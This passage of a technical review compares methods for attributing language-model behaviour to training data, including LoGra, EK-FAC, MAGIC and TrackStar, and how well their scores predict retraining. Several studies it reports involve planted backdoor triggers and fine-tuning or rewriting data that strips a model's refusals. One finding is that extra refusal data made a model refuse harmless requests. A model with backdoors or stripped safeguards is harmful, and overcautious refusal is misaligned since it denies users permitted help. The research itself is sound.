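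Their own method, LoGra, uses the same structure as EK-FAC. A layer's gradient is built from inputs and output gradients, so LoGra projects those two lists separately before multiplying them together. It therefore never forms the full gradient, and its projection matrices take up about 1 gigabyte. Reducing the example's 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs to 64 each shrinks the layer's gradient from 4 million numbers to 4,096.

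Choe and colleagues compared LoGra with EK-FAC using Llama3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and a billion tokens of web text. For 256 queries, they estimated that EK-FAC would need 11,300 hours on an A100 chip, or about $45,000 at the prices they quote. LoGra scored pairs of documents and queries about 6,500 times as fast, so the same job would take under two hours. But LoGra must first compute and store gradients for all the data, which would take about 60 hours at the speed they report. The stored gradients took up 3.5 terabytes, compared with 89 gigabytes for EK-FAC. At that rate, storing gradients for the 15 trillion tokens of Llama 3's pretraining data would take about 50 petabytes.

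Projection loses some information. On networks small enough to retrain many times, LoGra's scores predicted the effects of removing data slightly less well than EK-FAC's. A larger projection loses less but needs more storage and slows queries. In a test described in *LoRIF*, LoGra took 211 seconds to score 1,000 queries against 233,000 passages, and spent 96% of that time loading gradients from disk.

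LoRIF reduces the amount of data to load by storing each layer's projected gradient as a product of one column and one row. A 64-by-64 matrix then takes 128 numbers instead of 4,096. Together with a compressed Hessian, this cut the time to 7 seconds. The extra compression makes the scores less accurate, but a larger projection can make up for the loss and still take less storage than LoGra. In the largest test, LoRIF scored 3.8 million fine-tuning examples for a model with 70 billion parameters.

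### Cheaper substitutes

Other methods reduce computation by changing what they measure. The most direct substitute is the similarity of two gradients, measured by their dot product or cosine. It leaves out the Hessian, so it ignores how the other training documents limit a document's effect on the model. If computing gradients takes most of the computation, leaving out the Hessian saves too little to be worthwhile, because the method still needs a gradient for every document.

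Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, avoid computing gradients for the training documents. They train two copies of the model for ten steps each on a text the model generated, one to make the text more likely and the other to make it less likely. They then measure the loss of every training document under both copies and rank highest the documents whose losses differ most.

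The influence formula gives a reason to expect this to work. Because the Hessian is symmetric, the score stays the same if the query and the document are swapped. So, to first order, a small step that fits the model better to the query affects the document's loss as much as a small step that fits it better to the document affects the query's loss. Berdoz and colleagues keep only the diagonal of their substitute for the Hessian, which ignores how parameters interact. They also use the absolute difference in loss, so a document that made the text less likely can rank as high as one that made it more likely. Although measuring a document's loss takes less computation than computing its gradient, every new query needs two new copies of the model and another pass over the whole corpus.

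Berdoz and colleagues tested the method on two small models, one trained on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia abstracts and one on 2 million tokens of literature. They trained the Wikipedia model for one more step on the ten top-ranked passages and measured how much the probability of the generated text changed. The change averaged 78% for their method, 57% for BM25, and 9% for randomly chosen passages. This test ignores whether the probability rose or fell, which suits their method because its score is also unsigned. They got better evidence by retraining the literature model without the top-ranked passages, which raised the loss on the generated text more than removing passages chosen by other methods did, but they tried this on only four texts.

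Retrieval leaves out gradients altogether. Steerling-8B, a language model from the company Guide Labs, comes with a tool that finds the training passages most similar in meaning to its output. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) explain in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that a separate model turned each of about 11 billion passages into a list of 1,024 numbers. When Steerling writes something, a small network converts its internal representation of that text into a list of the same kind, and the tool looks up the nearest passages. Each passage's list is compressed to 64 bytes, so the index covers 1.5 trillion tokens in 808 gigabytes, thousands of times less storage per token than LoGra used.

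The index is accurate as a search tool. When tested with passages it already contained, it returned the same passage among the ten nearest results 96.8% of the time. But this test doesn't measure whether a passage affected the model. Madsen and colleagues call their method "a scalable proxy for influence rather than a faithful or causal account". It is closer to finding texts that corroborate the model's output than texts that contributed to it.

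### What the software can handle in 2026

Researchers can now run most of these methods with free software. In *DATTRI-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared their library with three others on Qwen models of up to 110 billion parameters, using four H200 chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each. The table shows how many 512-token documents each library scored per second with EK-FAC.

| Library | 0.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 32 billion | 110 billion |
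|---|---|---|---|---|
| dattri-LLM | 337 | 83.9 | 16.1 | 5.6 |
| LogIX | 49.9 | 24.2 | 6.9 | failed |
| Kronfluence | 8.3 | failed | failed | failed |
| Bergson | 2.9 | 0.5 | failed | failed |

The gaps are partly due to compression. dattri-LLM and LogIX projected the inputs and output gradients down to 64 numbers each before fitting EK-FAC, while Kronfluence and Bergson used the full matrices. dattri-LLM also saves time without losing accuracy by choosing, for each layer and operation, whether to keep the inputs and output gradients separate or multiply them together. For the example layer, keeping them separate takes less space for documents of up to 800 tokens.

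Each of these runs scored only 512 documents, against one query, or four for the largest models. At 5.6 documents per second, 10 million documents would take three weeks on the same four chips, and a trillion tokens would take about 11 years. A long run would be somewhat faster per document, because the measured time includes fitting EK-FAC. Scanning all of a leading model's pretraining data would still require a very large cluster.

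*Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), which describes another library, suggests storing compressed gradients when there will be many queries. For a few queries fixed in advance, the software can instead read through the training data once and keep only the scores, with no need for compression. On one machine with eight A100 chips, Bergson could handle a model with 72 billion parameters using gradient dot products, but only 14 billion using EK-FAC.

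Quirke and colleagues recommend unrolled differentiation, which follows the training run, or the closest approximation to it, when money and time allow. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and retrained it 400 times on altered data to compute each method's linear datamodeling score (LDS). This score is the rank correlation between the predicted and measured effects of removing sets of training data. MAGIC, an exact form of unrolled differentiation, scored 0.98. SOURCE, which approximates it from a few checkpoints, scored 0.39, EK-FAC 0.26, and TrackStar, a method that projects gradients, 0.18. But MAGIC requires carrying out the training run being explained. When a developer releases only the finished model, outsiders can use MAGIC for their own fine-tuning but not for the original pretraining.

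## Do the scores predict what happens when the data are changed?

EK-FAC had a far lower LDS than MAGIC in Quirke and colleagues' experiment. Grosse and colleagues' results for large models depend on EK-FAC, so it matters whether a low LDS discredits the attribution scores and what a high LDS would prove.

### How the linear datamodeling score works

In a *retraining test*, we change the training data, train again and compare the outcome with the prediction from the influence scores. Suppose a method gives four documents influence scores of +4 (A), +2 (B), +1 (C) and −3 (D) for some query. To predict the outcome of training on only some of the documents, we add up their scores. We then train a model on each of the six possible pairs and measure the log-probability it assigns to the query's answer.

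| Documents | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Measured log-probability | Measured rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 6 | 1 | −1.1 | 3 |
| A, C | 5 | 2 | −0.8 | 1 |
| B, C | 3 | 3 | −0.9 | 2 |
| A, D | 1 | 4 | −1.6 | 4 |
| B, D | −1 | 5 | −1.7 | 5 |
| C, D | −2 | 6 | −2.4 | 6 |

With $d$ for the difference between a pair's two ranks and $n$ for the number of pairs, the rank correlation is

$$\text{LDS} = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 6}{6 \times 35} \approx 0.83$$

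The prediction was wrong for A and B together, as would happen if both stated the same fact. B would then add little once the model had seen A, but adding their separate scores doesn't account for this overlap. The LDS depends only on ranks, so multiplying every score by 1,000 would leave it unchanged. A high LDS therefore doesn't show that a method predicts the size of an effect correctly.

Real tests use random subsets of much larger datasets. In *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) used 100 subsets, trained up to 100 models on each, and averaged the results to reduce the effect of chance. When the subsets left out only one training example, the correlations dropped sharply for every method they tested. So the LDS is mainly evidence about large groups of documents, but people who use attribution usually read the top ten. A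 more direct way to check the top of a ranking is to remove the highest-scoring examples, retrain, and see whether the model now gets the query wrong.

### A negative result

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) concluded fairly firmly that they do not. They fine-tuned two chat models of about 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 and Mistral, with LoRA, a technique that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. They tested three influence methods: LiSSA, an approximation called DataInf that needs less computation, and a dot product of gradients. They compared these with RepSim, which uses no gradients and measures how similar the model's internal representations of two texts are.

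The table shows how often the top-ranked training example for Llama 2 was of the expected kind. A trigger is a phrase that sets off harmful behaviour planted during fine-tuning.

| What the top example should share with the query | Influence methods | RepSim |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content (half of the data harmful) | 92.5–95% | 97.5% |
| Harmful content (8% harmful) | 0.1–7.3% | 97.7% |
| Emotion, out of five | 27–33% | 88.5% |
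| Grammatical transformation, out of ten | 14–39% | 100% |
| Type of arithmetic problem, out of ten | 98–99% | 100% |
| Trigger (only one in use) | 72–73% | 100% |
| Trigger, out of five | 26–43% | 100% |

Harmful examples made up 8% of the data, so picking at random would have succeeded 8% of the time, and the influence methods did no better than that.

For most of these tasks, Li and colleagues assumed that the influential examples were those of the same kind as the query. That may be wrong, since an angry sentence might help a model to label a joyful one, for instance by teaching it the format of the task. The evidence from the harmful examples is stronger because fine-tuning runs support the assumption there. Llama 2 complied with 0.48% of harmful requests after training on harmless examples alone, and with 90% after training on a mixture of 230 harmless and 20 harmful ones. Those 20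 examples were clearly responsible as a group, yet the influence methods rarely ranked one of them first. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned models on only the examples that each method had selected. Models trained on RepSim's selections did better on emotions and grammar, and all methods did about equally well on arithmetic.

One of the three causes Li and colleagues propose is that damping outweighs the Hessian. If the Hessian has few directions of real curvature, the inverse of the damped matrix is close to a multiple of the identity, and the calculation reduces to a dot product of gradients. This would explain why LiSSA and the plain dot product gave such similar results. Another proposed cause is uncertain convergence, since they found that accuracy was unstable during fine-tuning.

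The last cause they propose, which they consider the most fundamental, is that changes in parameters do not correspond to changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmful data and on harmless data moved the parameters equally far, yet only the harmful data removed the model's safeguards. This argument is weaker than it looks, because an influence score multiplies the parameter shift by the query gradient, so two shifts of equal length in different directions can have very different scores. The other two causes concern the quality of the estimates, which later methods improved.

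### Following the training run

Unrolled differentiation applies even to a run that never converges. Suppose that document $z$ appears once, at step $k$, in a batch of $B$ documents, and let $\eta_k$ be the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. Giving the document slightly more weight adds a small push to the parameters at that step. Every later step then modifies the push, because the gradients at the displaced parameters are a little different. For plain gradient descent over $T$ steps, the effect on the final parameters is

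$$\frac{d\theta_T}{d\epsilon} = -\frac{\eta_k}{B}\,(I - \eta_{T-1}H_{T-1})\cdots(I - \eta_{k+1}H_{k+1})\,\nabla L(z, \theta_k)$$

where $H_t$ is the Hessian for the batch at step $t$. With a learning rate of 0.1, a direction of curvature 1 retains 90% of the push at each step, so only 12% is left after 20 steps. A direction of curvature 0.01 retains 98%. Training in effect forgets early documents quickly in some directions and slowly in others.

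The exact calculation needs the parameters at every step. When Bae, Lin and colleagues wrote, the largest model on which anyone had done it had 300,000 parameters. Their method, SOURCE, instead divides the run into a few segments and treats the gradients and the Hessian as constant within each. They used three segments and six saved checkpoints in most experiments. Over a segment of $K$ steps, the push in a direction of curvature $\sigma$ then adds up to the document's average gradient multiplied by

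$$\frac{1 - e^{-\eta K \sigma}}{\sigma}$$

If $\eta$ is 0.1 and $K$ is 100, this factor is about 1 for a curvature of 1, the same as for an inverse Hessian. For a curvature of 0.001 it is about 10, whereas an inverse Hessian would give 1,000. The factor is smaller because 100 steps are too few to move the parameters far in such a flat direction. Damping has a similar effect, so the formula gives a reason to use damping and a value for it, $1/(\eta K)$.

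With six checkpoints, SOURCE takes about six times as much computation as EK-FAC influence functions, but it had the highest LDS on nearly every task that Bae and colleagues tried, with models up to a 120-million-parameter GPT-2. It did especially well where the classical assumptions fail, such as with models that stopped training early or trained on one dataset and then another. Language models also train in stages, and *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) points out that influence functions computed from the final model cannot separate a document's effect during pretraining from its effect during fine-tuning.

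*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids the approximations by working backwards through the training run, starting from the gradient of the query with respect to the final parameters. At each step, it restores the parameters and the batch, records how much each document's weight contributed, and passes the remaining gradient back to the previous step. It saves memory by recomputing most of the intermediate states rather than storing them all.

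MAGIC's LDS for an image classifier was 0.96 when a random 1% of the training data were dropped, compared with about 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned on instructions with LoRA, MAGIC's LDS was 0.97, while EK-FAC and a projection method did no better than guessing. MAGIC also predicted the size of the change in loss, whereas the other methods' predictions were off by orders of magnitude. Li and colleagues also used LoRA, so the failures they reported don't necessarily mean that a document's weight has no predictable effect in such models. MAGIC's LDS falls as more data are dropped, because the method uses a straight line to approximate the curved relationship between document weights and loss.

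In practice, this accuracy requires three to five times as much computation per query as training the model, so 100 separate queries would take as much computation as 300 to 500 training runs. An average over many test problems counts as one query, so an ability measured that way needs only one. The training procedure must also respond smoothly to small changes in the data's weights, and many standard procedures do not. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but then the documents used in those steps get no scores.

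### Where the remaining errors come from

The formula for plain gradient descent has a flaw when applied to language models because developers usually train them with AdamW. AdamW keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares, and uses them to choose a separate step size for each parameter. Removing a document changes those averages, which alters later steps in ways that the formula ignores. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) derived a version for AdamW. They tested it by removing one example from one training step, replaying the rest of the run, and comparing the real change in loss with the prediction. The table gives the rank correlations for their two language models.

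| Model and data | Learning rate | Formula for plain gradient descent | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Matching the optimizer helped everywhere, but a correlation of 0.28 is still low. Deng and colleagues found that nearly all the remaining error in small image classifiers came from linearization, and little from rounding and other hardware effects. Each step adds an error that grows with the learning rate, and the errors accumulate until the end of the run. For examples from the last few steps, the predicted ranking within a batch was almost perfect even at high learning rates.

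Pretraining looks like the hardest case, because training continues for a very long time after the early documents and learning rates are usually higher than in fine-tuning. Nobody has checked this at scale. The largest model in the study had about 1 billion parameters, and the analysis did not cover MAGIC. Deng and colleagues offer a way to spot unreliable scores without retraining. Their formula estimates the error in each score, and its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the actual errors, again in small image classifiers.

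### If two runs on the same data differ

Deng and colleagues replay a single run, and Ilyas and Engstrom likewise fix the starting parameters and the order of the documents. A document then has one definite effect, on one particular model. In ordinary retraining, chance also affects the result, so Ilyas and Engstrom divide the expected error of a prediction $\hat{f}$ in two:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat{f} - f)^2\right] = \left(\hat{f} - \mathbb{E}[f]\right)^2 + \text{Var}(f)$$

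Here $f$ is the outcome of a run on the changed data. A better attribution method can reduce the first term, but no method can remove the second, which comes from chance. Suppose a document raises an answer's log-probability by 0.01 on average, and the standard deviation between runs is 0.1. It would take about 800 training runs with the document and 800 without it for an effect of that size to be two standard errors from zero.

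Mlodozeniec and colleagues define a document's effect as a change in the whole distribution of outcomes. Let $X$ be the outcome of a random run with the document and $Y$ the outcome of one without it. The *mean influence* is $\mathbb{E}(X) - \mathbb{E}(Y)$, which the LDS tests if one averages over enough runs. Two other measures are the change in variance, $\text{Var}(Y) - \text{Var}(X)$, and the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to shift the outcomes of one distribution to obtain the other.

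Suppose that when a document is in the training data, half of all runs give an answer a log-probability of −1 and the other half −3, while without it every run gives −2. The document's mean influence is zero, but removing it lowers the variance from 1 to 0, and the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions is 1. A test that compares only averages would not detect this effect, although the document determines whether the outcome of training is predictable. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found milder cases among handwritten digits. They used influence functions to pick training images whose removal should make the results vary less, and the results did vary less after retraining without them. They propose extending the LDS to measures such as variance and Wasserstein distance.

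Explaining why an existing model gave an answer requires measuring the effect on that model. A claim that a kind of text gives rise to an ability is about what generally happens in training, so testing it requires several runs. MAGIC can do both because its results can be averaged over random seeds, but each additional seed requires repeating the computation. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) applies the distributional approach to large language models in a local form that takes less computation, sampling parameter settings near those of a single trained model.

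### Deleting, repeating and rewriting

Deleting a document with a high positive score should weaken the behaviour, and repeating the document should strengthen it. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested both predictions on the fine-tuning data of four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. The behaviour was abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They used EK-FAC to score each example's effect on 300 such questions, then selected the highest-scoring 2.5% and the lowest-scoring 2.5%. In one high-scoring example, the user asks for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the response explains that a fictional character has none.

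They then retrained each model from the same starting point, with the data in the same order, after deleting the chosen examples or doubling their weight. The effects were weak, inconsistent and sometimes opposite to the prediction. Trying other weights did not help. In further runs, they kept the chosen questions but replaced the responses with either refusals or attempted answers. This changed abstention strongly in the intended direction, and by more than rewriting randomly chosen examples did.

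They repeated the experiment on the largest model with refusals of harmful requests as the target. The table shows the model's scores on one benchmark of harmful requests, where higher means safer. The unmodified model scored 0.79.

| Change to the examples | Highest-scoring examples | Random examples |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Double the weight | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Rewrite to refuse | 0.88 | 0.80 |
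| Rewrite to comply | 0.33 | 0.35 |

Deleting the examples that the influence scores credited with teaching the model to refuse made almost no difference. Rewriting those examples to comply greatly weakened refusal, but rewriting random examples weakened it nearly as much, so the influence scores added little there. They added more on another benchmark, HarmBench, where the model's score fell from 0.84 to 0.42 with selected examples and to 0.63 with random ones. Rewriting the selected examples to refuse made the model turn down many more harmless requests.

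Luo and colleagues conclude that influence scores can help find good places to intervene even when they fail to predict the effects of deletion or repetition. This makes the scores useful but does not verify them, because a rewritten response has a different gradient, and its effect is therefore weak evidence of what the original response contributed. The method also needs a behaviour with an obvious opposite, as with refusing and complying, and it is unclear what the opposite of being able to add numbers would be.

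Deletion may have had a weak effect because the model learned the same behaviour from the remaining 97.5% of the data. In that case, even perfect scores would predict only a small change. Another possible explanation is that EK-FAC ranked the examples badly. Luo and colleagues did not try a method that follows the training run, so their experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Do the methods agree with one another?

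Retraining takes a lot of compute, so it would help if different methods at least picked out the same documents. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods from four families. The families are based on gradients, the model's internal states, text similarity as judged by a separate model, and shared words. Schoenegger and Roth fine-tuned seven models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on each of five datasets, and compared the methods' scores for 1,000 documents in every case.

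Rankings from different families of methods had little in common, and the correlation between gradient methods and text similarity was negligible. Judging from individual cases, the rankings may differ because BM25 often picked documents that shared a prompt template with the query, while gradient methods and text similarity tended to group documents by the kind of response. For example, both grouped safety refusals with statements of a model's knowledge cutoff, despite the difference in topic.

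Schoenegger and Roth also ran an easier test, which was whether one method's scores can predict which of two documents another method ranks higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only between methods in the same family, and between families it exceeded 65% only for shared words and text similarity. Some gradient methods did well on this test although their full rankings were almost uncorrelated. Schoenegger and Roth interpret this as agreement on the relative importance of documents. But they fitted the prediction separately for each query and allowed a negative weight, so it could also succeed when one ranking was roughly the reverse of the other. If 75% of pairs were in the same order, Kendall's rank correlation would be 0.5 rather than near zero.

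If two attribution methods are meant to measure the same contribution but produce unrelated rankings, at least one of them is wrong, and a conclusion about a model's sources may depend on which one a researcher chose. Agreement is less informative because the two methods could share an error.

### Fidelity or usefulness

Most of this work uses retraining as the standard for judging attribution. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, argue that attribution should instead be judged by whether it improves decisions about future training data. A document that once helped form an ability may now be redundant, and one that had no effect early on may become useful once the model has learned the prerequisites. Even a perfectly accurate ranking of past contributions would therefore be a poor guide to choosing future data.

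Matlin and colleagues want researchers to look for the properties that make documents valuable, turn them into general selection rules, and test the rules on new data. The rules would have to outperform simpler ones, such as filtering by how well a small model predicts each text, using the same total computation, including the computation spent on attribution. They report no experiments of their own, but they say their position would be refuted if rules derived from attribution did not win such a comparison.

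Coalson and colleagues used EK-FAC to trace toxic language in a model with 160 million parameters. Dropping the 10% of documents with the highest scores reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Dropping half of the documents reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The ranking was a poor guide to which documents to delete, because the scores didn't reliably separate toxic passages from common function words and odd tokens in harmless text. After correcting for this and penalizing small clusters of tokens instead of whole documents, Coalson and colleagues cut toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10 with little loss of fluency.

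A defender of fidelity can reply that a method can easily be useful for the wrong reasons. A search by topic may find good training data without showing how any document affected the model. Bae, Lin and colleagues note that success on practical tasks often has no clear connection to predicting the effects of retraining, and Luo and colleagues' rewriting results are an example. Improving the next model doesn't make a false account of an ability's sources any more useful to someone who wants to know where the ability came from.

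The other side replies that "fidelity" is ambiguous. Removing a document, changing its weight and replacing the whole data mixture are different interventions, and Matlin and colleagues point out that an estimate for one does not carry over to another. Standard influence functions estimate something different from all three, a small adjustment of the finished model. Even an accurate estimate is of limited value if it answers a question that no developer faces.

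Deng and colleagues used influence scores to choose training examples during a run. In all four of their settings, they got better data with the formula that matched the AdamW optimizer than with the mismatched one, so greater fidelity made the scores more useful. But scores that estimated an example's effect only 2 to 10 steps ahead worked as well as scores for the entire run, or better. Estimating a document's effect over the full run is more ambitious, but it also accumulates more error.

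Scores used to trace abilities must be faithful as well as useful, because the claim that certain documents produced an ability is about what happened in training. Matlin and colleagues' own programme also needs retraining tests. If a promising data property fails on new data, either the property was irrelevant or the influence scores used to identify it were wrong. To find out which, Matlin and colleagues recommend checking the scores against retrained small models before discarding the property.

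## Do the top-ranked documents contain what the model learned?

Influence scores are simple to check for single facts and rules of grammar, because researchers can predict which documents should matter. If a model completes "Paris is the capital of" with "France", the top-ranked documents should presumably include some that state this fact, but often they don't. Either the scores are wrong, or the model learned the fact from other text.

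### Word search against attribution

Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, built the first benchmark for tracing facts. They fine-tuned mT5, a multilingual model, on Wikipedia sentences labeled with the facts they state, training it to fill in a name blanked out of each sentence. They then selected facts that the model got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards. For each fact, an attribution method had to rank a set containing all the sentences that state it and up to 300 others.

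The measure was the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which is 1 if a sentence stating the fact always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. The keyword search BM25, which does not use the model, had an MRR of 0.78. TracIn, which compares gradients at several checkpoints, reached 0.62 at best. Comparing the model's internal representations gave 0.64, and combining that comparison with TracIn gave 0.68.

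Two features of the benchmark favoured BM25. The queries shared many words with the sentences, and mT5 had already seen all of Wikipedia in pretraining. If the model almost knew a fact before fine-tuning, the fine-tuning sentences that stated it had small gradients, a problem Akyürek and colleagues call saturation. To avoid it, they invented 5,000 entities with names like "entity-4" and "IV-entity" and made up random facts about them. On these facts, TracIn's MRR was 1.00 and BM25's was 0.88. On average, 99.5% of TracIn's ten highest-ranked sentences stated the fact, compared with 52% of BM25's. Gradients can therefore identify the source of a fact when there is only one kind of source, at least among a few hundred candidates.

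Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, questioned whether sentences that state a fact are the right ones for an attribution method to find. On the same benchmark, their projection method had an MRR of 0.42, below BM25's 0.77. For 50 queries that the model had answered correctly, they then removed part of the fine-tuning data and retrained. Removing the Wikipedia abstracts that TRAK ranked highest reduced accuracy by 34%, compared with 10% for those that BM25 ranked highest and 12% for those labelled as stating the facts.

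Park and colleagues suggest that the model may combine facts. From "The largest pyramid is in Giza" and "Giza is a city in Egypt", it could work out which country has the largest pyramid, though neither sentence states the answer. Or it may learn a pattern, such as how English forms the names of nationalities, and apply it to a new country. Another explanation is that the model had seen Wikipedia in pretraining, so removing a fact from the fine-tuning data did not remove it from everything the model had read.

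### TrackStar and a whole pretraining corpus

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) avoided the complication of fine-tuning by tracing facts to pretraining data. They trained models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on C4, a web corpus of 365 million passages and 160 billion tokens. Their method, TrackStar, scores every passage, with no keyword search beforehand. The score of document $z$ for query $q$ is

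$$\frac{G(z) \cdot G(q)}{\|G(z)\|\,\|G(q)\|}, \qquad G(z) = R^{-1/2} P\, \frac{\nabla L(z)}{\sqrt{V}}$$

$V$ holds the typical squared gradient of each parameter, which the optimizer had already estimated during training. Dividing the gradient by the square root of $V$ stops a few parameters with very large gradients from dominating the score. $P$ is a random projection that shortens the gradient to 65,536 numbers.

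$R$ approximates the Hessian after projection, and Chang and colleagues estimated it from the gradients of both the queries and the documents. Their queries followed templates such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:", so many documents scored well only because they resembled the template. Including the queries in $R$ reduces the weight of features the queries share. Finally, they divided the score by the magnitudes of the query's and document's gradients. Without this step, long and irrelevant passages often rank near the top because their gradients are large.

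Chang and colleagues tested these corrections on 5,415 facts, using 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences as candidates. A plain dot product of projected gradients had an MRR of 0.06. Dividing by the gradients' lengths raised it to 0.27, and the full method reached 0.37. TRAK scored 0.40 in their replication of the older test, which had about 300 distractors, but only 0.001 when it searched all the sentences.

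They also tested whether the top documents affected the model. They trained the finished model for one more step on a single document and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer. The table gives the average change, in percentage points, for the ten highest-ranked documents.

| Ranking method | MRR, Wikipedia sentences | Change in probability | MRR, C4 | Change in probability |
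|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.59 | +0.41 | 0.69 | +0.83 |
| Gecko, a text-similarity model | 0.62 | +0.31 | 0.64 | +0.54 |
| TrackStar | 0.37 | +0.90 | 0.34 | +2.11 |
| Sentences labelled as stating the fact | – | +0.52 | – | – |

BM25 was better than TrackStar at finding documents that state a fact, but TrackStar was better at finding documents that influence the model's answer. Even the sentences labelled as stating the fact influenced the answer less than the documents TrackStar retrieved.

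This test favours TrackStar because the similarity of two gradients roughly determines the effect of one training step. It also measures what the finished model can still learn, which may differ from what it learned earlier. Because of saturation, a sentence stating a fact the model learned long ago will barely change it, even if the model originally learned the fact from such sentences. The small effect of fact-stating sentences is therefore weak evidence about their role in pretraining.

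TrackStar's MRR rose with model size and with the amount of training. Chang and colleagues take this to suggest that more capable models rely more on documents that state the facts. But even on the largest model, the labelled sentences had less effect than the text TrackStar retrieved.

Some of the other passages that TrackStar ranked first are easy to explain. When the 8-billion-parameter model correctly answered that Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema's native language was Dutch, the top passage gave his birthplace as Amsterdam. For the fact that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California who writes about Ethiopia. The model may have guessed the city from the name. For Disneyland being named after Walt Disney, the top passage said that Gerlaw City is named after Robert Gerlaw. But for Cadillac's origin in Detroit, the top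 passage was an announcement for a comics podcast, with no apparent connection to cars.

For facts whose two entities appeared together in 100 to 1,000 passages, close to 40% of the top ten passages stated the fact. Another 40% contained at least a partial match for one entity's name. The share that stated the fact was lower for the most common facts, perhaps because of saturation. Some of those queries were also faulty, such as one about which country "City" is in.

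### Removing a rule or a fact before training

Labels show which sentences state a fact, but not whether the model needed those sentences to learn it. Sindlinger and colleagues checked this with their pairs of models. In each pair, one model was trained on all the data and the other on the data without the sentences where a filter had found a chosen property. They kept only the queries that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, then tested whether influence scores for the full model identified the removed sentences.

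The models were small and used the GPT-2 design. They had 125 million parameters when trained on 68 million to 1.3 billion tokens, and 356 million when trained on 5.6 billion. The data came from Common Corpus, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text. The properties included four grammatical phenomena, which Sindlinger and colleagues tested with pairs of sentences. A model passed on a pair if it gave the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing would succeed half the time. The table shows the results for training on 5.6 billion tokens.

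| Phenomenon | Correct and incorrect example | Full model | Filtered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself / herself | 75.0% | 49.9% |
| Words that need a negative or similar context | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | 86.0% | 54.0% |
| Quantifiers after "there" | There are few cars / There are all cars | 98.1% | 91.3% |
| Word order after "which" | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | 58.7% | 44.5% |

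Removing the sentences lowered accuracy to near or below chance for every phenomenon except quantifiers. That exception may be partly due to sentences the filter missed. When Sindlinger and colleagues checked 100 candidate sentences by hand, they found that the filter had caught only 78% of those with a relevant quantifier. For word order after "which", it had caught 62%, and 38% of the sentences it flagged were false positives.

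They then scored 5 million sentences with three methods: a plain comparison of gradients (GradSim), TrackStar, and K-FAC, the simpler relative of EK-FAC. To isolate the phenomenon, they subtracted each sentence's score for the incorrect example from its score for the correct one. The next table shows the share of the top ten sentences that had the property, again for 5.6 billion tokens.

| Phenomenon | Number of pairs | GradSim | TrackStar | K-FAC |
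|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive pronouns | 354 | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |
| Words that need a negative or similar context | 33 | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| Quantifiers after "there" | 69 | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| Word order after "which" | 191 | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |

BM25 scored 100% on reflexive pronouns, matched K-FAC on word order, and did worse than the best influence method on the other two. The perfect score means little because a method that matches words could hardly fail on reflexives. The filter for them searched for words like "himself", and the two examples in a pair differed only in that word.

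For facts, Sindlinger and colleagues used a benchmark of 7,731 relations between two entities, such as a country and its capital. Few of these appeared often enough in the Common Corpus sample, so they also trained a model on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. They considered only facts whose two entities appeared together in at least ten sentences. At best, 35% of the ten top-ranked sentences named both entities for the Common Corpus model, and 26% did for the Wikipedia model. TrackStar did slightly better than K-FAC.

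BM25 did worse on facts, mainly because the score for an incorrect statement was subtracted from the score for the correct one. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" differ only in the country, so the search in effect looked for any mention of France. BM25 improved substantially when it ranked sentences by the correct statement alone.

### What the other sentences had in common

Many sentences counted as misses for grammar were still related to the grammatical phenomenon. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive pronoun, but it matches a male noun with a male pronoun. For "anymore" and similar words, some top sentences had only the negation and others had only the word. K-FAC's top sentences for reflexives became less direct as the training set grew, whereas Chang and colleagues found the opposite trend for facts as models got larger.

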